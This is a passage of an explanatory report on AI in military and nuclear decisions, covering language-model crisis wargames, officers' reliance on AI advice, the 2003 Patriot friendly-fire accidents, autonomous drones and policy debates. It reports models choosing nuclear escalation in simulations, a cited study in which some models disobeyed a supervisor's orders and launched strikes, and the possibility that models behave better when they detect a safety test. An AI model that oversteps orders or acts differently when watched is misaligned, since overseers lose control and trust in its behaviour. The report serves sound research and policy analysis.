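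One participant argued that delay is useful in a crisis because slow diplomacy between people gives both sides time to step back. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, by contrast, treats adopting AI as a race. Faster analysis could give a president more time to think, but only if the military does not use the saved time to act sooner.

The Federation of American Scientists suggests explicit limits on AI in launch decisions, and a special programme to test how the systems handle deliberate deception and how well officers work with them. The Federation would start with safer uses, such as maintenance and finding software flaws, and stop these from gradually spreading into decisions. The people who would write the rules often don't understand the models, and the developers often don't understand nuclear operations. A useful first test might be to recreate the 1979 accident on equipment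 disconnected from the real system, and see whether officers with an AI adviser still check the satellites and radars themselves.

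## Language models playing leaders in simulated crises

An AI adviser might push a government towards nuclear war by giving bad advice, even if nobody had deceived it or tampered with it. Limits on its intelligence would not prevent this, because poor judgement is one of those limits and would be the danger. Researchers have tested how language models judge such situations by having them play national leaders in simulated crises.

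### Two nuclear powers and thirty choices

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had language models lead two fictional nuclear powers that loosely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against a copy of itself, which made 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn had four steps:

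1. Each model assessed the crisis and its opponent.
2. It predicted the opponent's next move.
3. It announced what it intended to do, then chose an action, which could be different. Neither side could see the other's choice.
4. The game revealed both actions and generally gave territory to the side that had escalated further. A big enough lead won the game.

The models chose from 30 actions, which ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Any nuclear-level action, even a threat, had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of accidentally becoming more severe. The opponent saw the result but could not tell that it was an accident.

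Each model played 14 times, counting both sides of the game against its copy. The table shows how many times it reached each level.

| Model | Tactical nuclear strike or higher | Threat to destroy cities or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | none |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2 of 14 |

Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. GPT-5.2 chose a final warning in one game and several tactical strikes in another, but accidents turned both into all-out war. It had described the tactical strikes as "strictly limited to military targets".

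Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of games, or 20 of the 21. This probably overstates the number of games with an actual strike, because the category includes threats against cities, which rank above tactical use on the scale. Payne mentions three cases in which a side made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon, so there may have been strikes in as few as 17 games. The King's College London headline *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses the same percentage for a milder category, games in which both sides at least threatened nuclear use.

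Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, but no model ever chose one, even when losing. The opponent de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear moves.

### What deadlines changed

Nine games could run for up to 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline between 12 and 20 turns, when the side with more territory would win. GPT-5.2 reached the level of a tactical strike in all eight of its appearances with a deadline, but in only one of its six without. It won six of its eight games with a deadline and none of the four games it played against other models without one.

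Payne suspects that OpenAI's safety training made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate, and that this reluctance gave way when restraint meant certain defeat. Outsiders can't check this without knowing how OpenAI trained the model. The games with deadlines also had different stories from the games without them. In one, the models read that an enemy attack was imminent and that success "requires decisive nuclear action". But GPT-5.2 also reached the level of tactical strikes in a contest over mining rights, so the deadline probably mattered.

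The models also misjudged each other. Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding preparations for a real strike, but still predicted only another threat. GPT-5.2 then issued its final warning, which an accident turned into all-out war. In another game, Claude was close to victory one turn before the deadline and judged that GPT-5.2's resolve might be weakening, but GPT-5.2 threatened Claude's cities and won.

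These mistakes and the change under deadlines are more worrying than the overall rate of nuclear use, because the rules rewarded escalation. A person playing for points might have escalated too. The games are therefore weak evidence of how often these models would recommend nuclear weapons in a real crisis, but better evidence that a model can seem restrained in one test and behave very differently in the next.

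### Earlier games

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had the same model play eight fictional nations in one world for 14 simulated days. The nations could choose from 27 actions, including trade agreements, cyberattacks and nuclear strikes. The researchers told the model that these actions would have real-world consequences and did not mention a simulation.

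All five models escalated to some extent, even when the game began without a conflict, and the escalation sometimes came suddenly. Nuclear strikes were rare in most cases:

- GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons.
- GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 used them in about 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of their actions.
- A version of GPT-4 without safety training used them in about 7 per cent. It once explained, "We have it! Let's use it."

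*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The game had two moves and 21 possible actions, none of them nuclear. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the actions. How aggressive the models were depended partly on whether the researchers asked them to write out a discussion between the players or just state the team's decision. The models also failed to reflect differences in the players' backgrounds. Payne describes the models as significantly more aggressive than the experts, but Lamparth and colleagues say only that the models can be.

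### The same model in different tests

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight newer models single questions instead of having them play a game. In the escalation questions, a model advised a real nuclear-armed country and chose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. Every model chose to use nuclear force in less than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude never did. The models chose to threaten nuclear force much more often, in 8 to 22 per cent of answers depending on the model.

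The answers also varied when the researchers repeated a question. All five answers matched on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. On 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some attempts and a non-nuclear one in others. Models chose nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea, but in about 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of that difference may be reasonable, since countries have different nuclear policies.

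In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) made a nuclear launch much more attractive. The model advised a country in a board game whose opponent had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate, so launching always won. The instructions, which did not mention civilians or morality, said that the country's leaders expected victory.

All three recent studies tested GPT-5.2. It chose nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers to Jensen and colleagues' escalation questions, but launched in all of Touchent's English-language games. In Payne's games, its choices depended heavily on the deadline. These results depend so much on each study's rules, goal and available actions that none can be taken as a measure of GPT-5.2's general tendency to use nuclear weapons.

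The list of actions can also leave out the answer a model would otherwise give. Jensen and colleagues repeated some of their questions with "None of the above" as an option, and the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation. They often combined the existing options or added conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure.

The language used in a simulation can also affect whether a model launches. When its side was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of Touchent's English-language runs and in none of the Japanese ones. In Japanese it often mentioned the harm to people, though its instructions didn't mention this.

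None of these decisions had real stakes, and the models may have detected that. Several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused when Touchent asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but answered when the same decision was a move in a game. They may be more careful in a real crisis than in a game. But a model that detects a safety test could behave better in the test than in use. In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026), models forecasting a real conflict involving Iran rated nuclear threats plausible but a detonation highly unlikely. Their forecasts evidently reflect how rarely countries use nuclear weapons, even if models use them often in games.

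### How people behave in similar games

Rivera and colleagues write that people in comparable war games tend to be more cautious than the models and to de-escalate more. They also cite research from long before language models existed, which found that war games relying heavily on computers were more likely to end in nuclear use. Some of the models' aggression may therefore arise because computer simulations make war abstract.

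In the most direct recent comparison, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (*LLMs as Strategic Actors*, 2026) gave six models the same briefings and choices as groups of American business students in four simulations, none about nuclear war. In the first round, the models made the same choice as the students 25 to 54 per cent of the time. This fell to between 16 and 33 per cent in the second round of the three longer simulations. Students and models both chose more severe actions as the crisis went on, but Claude and Gemini escalated more sharply than the students.

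The models mostly cited stability and cooperation as reasons for their choices. An officer might find such advice reassuring even when it recommends escalation. GPT-5.2 wrote about limited strikes in a similar tone in Payne's games.

Students are not heads of government, and neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues tested people alongside the models. Real leaders have not used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, but there have been few serious crises in that time. It is reasonable to think that models are less cautious than people in these games, though how much less is unknown.

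### Whether more capable models escalate less

Although GPT-4 behaved much more calmly than GPT-3.5 in 2024, later results don't suggest that the problem will disappear as models improve. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises a 2025 study of 12 newer models in which better reasoning did not prevent catastrophic choices. Some models disobeyed a supervisor's orders and launched nuclear strikes.

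Touchent tested three Claude models of different sizes. The table shows how often each one launched weapons in the English-language simulations. Launching was necessary to win only when the model's side was losing.

| Model | Losing badly | Even | Winning easily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5, the smallest | 10% | 33% | 7% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| Opus 4.6, the largest | 90% | 0% | 0% |

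Opus ranked between the extremes in overall aggression, but it distinguished most clearly between situations. It usually launched when that was the only way to win and never launched otherwise. This suggests that more capable models follow their goal more closely when deciding whether to escalate. That would be reassuring if the model had a sensible goal, but dangerous if someone had told it only to win.

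Three models from one company are not enough to establish a pattern, and GPT-5.2 launched almost every time, whether or not a launch was necessary. The best test would run several generations of models through the same game. Rivera and colleagues' comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 comes closest, but both models are now very old. Even GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 have since had several successors.

### From a game to a commander's decision

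In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Payne says that nobody is giving a chatbot control of missile silos, but that chatbots already advise human strategists. If a chatbot advised a launch, the order would still have to pass through other people and procedures, whereas a leader can make a nuclear threat in a speech. Models recommend threats far more often than strikes, and a threat in a crisis could lead the other side to put its forces on alert or attack first.

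Time pressure would make bad advice more dangerous. A president would have only a few minutes to respond to a missile warning, and GPT-5.2 became more aggressive under that kind of deadline. Staff would also have little time to ask the model again and discover that its answer changes.

Much then depends on whether officers follow bad advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice said to come from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

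In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, and the public in 9 per cent. These percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public. Both groups rejected correct advice more often, in about 45 per cent of trials.

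This is fairly good news, but comparing the shapes of aircraft is much easier than judging an enemy's intentions. Cadets also have less experience than senior commanders, and the AI gave them a simple answer instead of a persuasive argument. The cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer if they believed that the adviser, human or AI, had been tested extensively.

Kahn and colleagues also cite research showing that people make more errors of overreliance when automation is consistently accurate. A more accurate adviser could therefore cause more mistakes. If an AI were wrong 10 per cent of the time and officers followed 8 per cent of its wrong advice, it would mislead them in 0.8 per cent of cases. If a better AI were wrong only 2 per cent of the time, but officers trusted it enough to follow 60 per cent of its wrong advice, it would mislead them in 1.2 per cent. The better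 AI might still improve their decisions overall, but officers would be less likely to catch its remaining errors.

### Which armed forces use such advice

Several armed forces already use AI to support decisions in war. Kahn and colleagues name Israel's Gospel and Lavender, which help choose targets in Gaza, and Ukraine's Delta, GisArta and Kropyva, which combine battlefield data and make recommendations. The United States has used its Maven Smart System extensively in its war against Iran. Maven reportedly gets information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days.

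Kahn and colleagues do not describe any of these as language models, and it is harder to establish which armed forces use language models for planning. Rivera and colleagues report that the US Department of Defense was testing five language models on a simulated conflict by July 2023. A colonel involved said the military could deploy one "in the very near term". Companies including Palantir and Scale AI were then developing such systems for the US government. Jensen and colleagues, whose benchmark Scale AI later helped to produce, advise against using language models to make nuclear decisions.

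Before the war with Iran, an American unit using Maven needed only 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had used more than 2,000. If 20 people handle as many targets as 2,000 once did, each person has about a hundredth of the time to check each target.

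## Weapons that select and fire at targets without a human decision

The less time officers have to check each target, the less useful their check is, and an autonomous weapon removes that check. An AI in control of such a weapon doesn't need to hack into it, because an armed force has already given it access. Nor does the AI need much intelligence, since a missile launched by mistake is as deadly as any other. Official inquiries into accidents in 2003 show how such launches can happen even with software that few people would now call AI.

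### The Patriot accidents

Patriot is an American ground-based system for shooting down missiles. Its radar tracks objects in the sky, and its computer classifies them, partly by how they fly. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two aircraft from their own side, killing the two crew members of a British Tornado and the pilot of an American F/A-18. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* names the pilot as Lieutenant Nathan White.

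The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March 2003.

1. The pilot began to descend. Patriot's computer was looking for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. Its criteria covered many such missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and were so broad that a descending jet met them.
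2. The battery sent a signal asking the aircraft to identify itself as friendly. The Tornado didn't reply, most likely because of a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show.
3. The battery's screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight towards it. The crew had about one minute to decide.
4. They fired, as their rules for self-defence allowed.

If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. They had little other information to help them identify it. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider airspace. They also lacked the codes for a simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.

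A person decided to fire, so on a strict definition the Patriot was not acting as an autonomous weapon, but the crew's decision added very little to the computer's assessment. The Ministry of Defence found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and that their training had not focused on recognising false alarms. Unlike the officers who dismissed the false nuclear warnings of 1979 and 1980, the Patriot crew had no second source to check.

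The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, reviewed all the Patriot incidents. In the American case, the system mistook the aircraft for a ballistic missile. In a third incident, a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery. According to Fox News, the battery had mistakenly tracked the aircraft, and the pilot responded by bombing the battery's radar.

### Rare errors in a crowded sky

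Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi missiles during the war, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. If each of the roughly 60 Patriot units had observed every flight once, they would have made about 2.5 million observations of friendly aircraft. A system that mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile only once in a million observations would still have made two or three such mistakes.

An error rate that low is very hard to detect in advance. A trial with 10,000 friendly aircraft would have only about a 1 per cent chance of revealing even one mistake.

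The same record looks much worse when friendly fire is measured as a share of engagements. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory puts that share at 18 per cent for the Patriot, which matches two aircraft out of eleven targets. A weapon can identify nearly every aircraft correctly and still fire at a friendly one in almost one in five of its attacks, because most of the aircraft it detects are friendly. Nuclear warning systems have the same problem when real attacks are rare.

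The Defense Science Board found that the main identification system had performed "very poorly", as it had in many training exercises. The board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it, and recommended giving operators more control. Three deaths are well below this report's threshold for serious harm, but the same mistake with an airliner could kill more than 50 people at once.

### Drones that finish an attack alone

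In Ukraine, jamming has given both sides a reason to make drones more autonomous. The pilot of a small attack drone usually steers it by watching video from its camera. Jamming can break the radio link, and so can hills or buildings as the drone flies lower. Some drones therefore carry a small computer for the last part of the flight. The operator marks a target on the screen, the software tracks it in the camera image, and the drone continues towards it even if it loses contact with the operator.

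Some drones now in use can continue an attack after losing contact with their operator. A person still selects the target, but cannot call off the attack once contact is lost. If a drone flying at 25 metres a second loses contact 500 metres from a target vehicle, the drone has 20 seconds left before it hits. In that time a civilian could walk up to the vehicle, or the operator could realise that it belongs to their own side.

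Searching an area and choosing a target without help is much harder. Some makers say their drones can do it, but a successful demonstration doesn't show how often a drone would choose wrongly among smoke, camouflage and civilian traffic. Hit rates don't show this either if a person picked the targets. Judging such a drone also requires knowing how many vehicles it examined and correctly left alone, and how many of its attacks were mistakes.

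The two kinds of drone are hard to distinguish in practice, since a software update alone might turn one into the other. Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Counts of the weapons in use depend heavily on the definition.

Armed forces are preparing to use more autonomous weapons. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new American command for autonomous warfare (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Two months later, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

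### How the harm could spread beyond one weapon

**Many copies could make the same error.** Suppose 1,000 drones each have a 1 per cent chance of attacking the wrong vehicle. If their errors are independent, about ten will do so, and more than 50 almost certainly won't. If the errors come from a shared flaw that affects every drone at once, there is a 99 per cent chance that none attacks the wrong vehicle and a 1 per cent chance that all 1,000 do. The average is ten in both cases, but a shared flaw makes a disaster far more likely.

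The best evidence for this risk comes from ordinary computers, such as the millions that CrowdStrike's faulty file crashed. There seems to be no public record of a large fleet of weapons failing in this way. The Patriot accidents are a partial precedent. The same system shot down two aircraft within weeks, but the computer classified them differently, and several other things had to go wrong before the Tornado was lost. If drones attacked at different times and places, their owners would also have a chance to notice the first mistakes and ground the rest.

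**Opposing systems could react to each other faster than people can follow.** The third Patriot incident was a slow version of this, with a person involved in the response. The system wrongly treated an aircraft from its own side as a threat, and the aircraft's pilot then treated the system as a threat. If two hostile armies used automatic systems that each reacted in one second, the systems could respond to each other 60 times in the minute that the Tornado's attackers had to decide.

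Automated trading in the Flash Crash of 2010 is another partial precedent, but a stock exchange can halt trading for everyone, whereas no authority can switch off both sides' weapons at once. No publicly known battle has escalated through machines alone, so the evidence for this risk is mostly analogy. If the two sides had nuclear weapons, even a brief exchange of fire could start a dangerous crisis.

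**An intruder could take over a fleet of armed drones.** The evidence that AI can break into networks is much stronger than the evidence that anyone could seize drones this way. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but that is not a military network. An attacker could also corrupt the drones' software updates, as the attackers behind NotPetya did with other software.

A drone that can operate without a radio link is harder to hijack in flight because it doesn't have to accept commands, but its owner may also be unable to recall it. An intruder would probably do better to corrupt the software before launch, when the drones are connected for maintenance. Using several kinds of drone with separate software would limit the damage from intrusions and shared errors but make the fleet more expensive to maintain.

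### Reasons to use autonomous weapons

The strongest case for autonomy is missile defence. Patriot's automatic approach contributed to the deaths of three airmen, but the Defense Science Board counted eight of its nine engagements with Iraqi missiles as successes and the ninth as a probable success. None of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. The board thought heavy missile attacks would require a largely automatic design. A person who had to approve each shot might be too slow to stop dozens of missiles arriving together.

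Jamming is another reason for autonomy. If a drone needs constant contact with its pilot, an enemy can defeat it by blocking the signal. An army that gives up autonomy may have to expose more of its soldiers or use less accurate artillery.

Autonomous weapons might also make fewer mistakes than people. Soldiers get tired and frightened, and the pilot who attacked the Patriot battery was mistaken too. Those who fired on the Tornado thought they were about to be hit. An unmanned battery could be programmed to wait a little longer, since only equipment would be at risk. The claim that autonomous weapons would make fewer mistakes is plausible but has little evidence behind it so far. Showing it would require comparing people and machines in the same confusing conditions, including many where the right choice is not to fire.

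Opponents also object in principle to letting a machine decide that a person should die. The International Committee of the Red Cross's blog post *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) argues for a ban on autonomous weapons aimed at people. Such a ban would still allow autonomous defences against missiles, where the case for autonomy is strongest, but the Tornado's crew died because a missile-defence system misidentified their aircraft.

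### The Pentagon's own rules

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It allows autonomous weapons but requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing, and protection against failures and unauthorised interference. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development, and senior approval again before use.

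If a weapon cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or get input from an operator. A drone that has lost contact with its operator can only stop.

One exemption from the senior review covers systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks, as long as an operator supervises them and they are meant to target equipment, not people. Patriot would probably qualify in many of its uses. The exemption depends on what the weapon is intended to hit, but the 2003 accidents happened because Patriot misidentified its targets. The directive also excludes autonomous cyber weapons, so it would not cover an AI that attacked a power grid.

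Human Rights Watch (2023) criticises the directive for leaving the phrase about human judgment ambiguous and warns that the United States would lose exclusive control of any such weapons it sold abroad. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic notes that the rules do not apply to the CIA, the police or border agencies.

The directive was still in force in mid-2026, but the department can change its own policy without asking Congress. A Senate committee has proposed putting the review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The committee's draft defence bill would require ways for operators to intervene and take manual control, records of how a weapon selected its targets, and a register of failures and near misses. It would also forbid using AI to decide on a nuclear launch.

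A register of near misses might have been useful before 2003, when training exercises repeatedly showed the identification problem. But the committee also wants the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, and the office that would have to check that the weapons work faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

### Anthropic's refusal

AI companies can also restrict what armed forces do with their models. In early 2026 the Pentagon insisted on the right to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow their use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic challenged this in court.

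Anthropic's main objection to the weapons, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued, was that current models were not reliable enough. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be important for national defence. The objection will weaken if the models become more reliable. The Patriot figures suggest that the required standard is very high, and that ordinary testing could easily miss a system's failure to meet it.

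The Pentagon's position also has some merit, since an elected government arguably has a better claim than a company to decide which lawful weapons a country uses. One company's refusal is a limited safeguard because armed forces can turn to another supplier or an open-weight model, and a small drone can track a vehicle with much simpler software than Claude.

### The talks at the United Nations

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. Its latest review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without agreement to negotiate a binding treaty on these weapons. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the convention works by consensus, so opposition from the United States, Russia and other major military powers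 was enough to block agreement.

The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that the existing laws of war cover autonomous weapons, but most participating governments replied that those laws were not designed for automated targeting. The conference gave a group of experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument. The states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding.

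The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reports wide support for a treaty, though Jurist describes the 98 as states "supporting or open to" negotiating one.

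Those states could negotiate a treaty elsewhere without waiting for consensus, but it would not bind the military powers that stayed out. It would also be difficult to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but they may not be able to tell from looking at a drone whether it waits for a person to choose its target.
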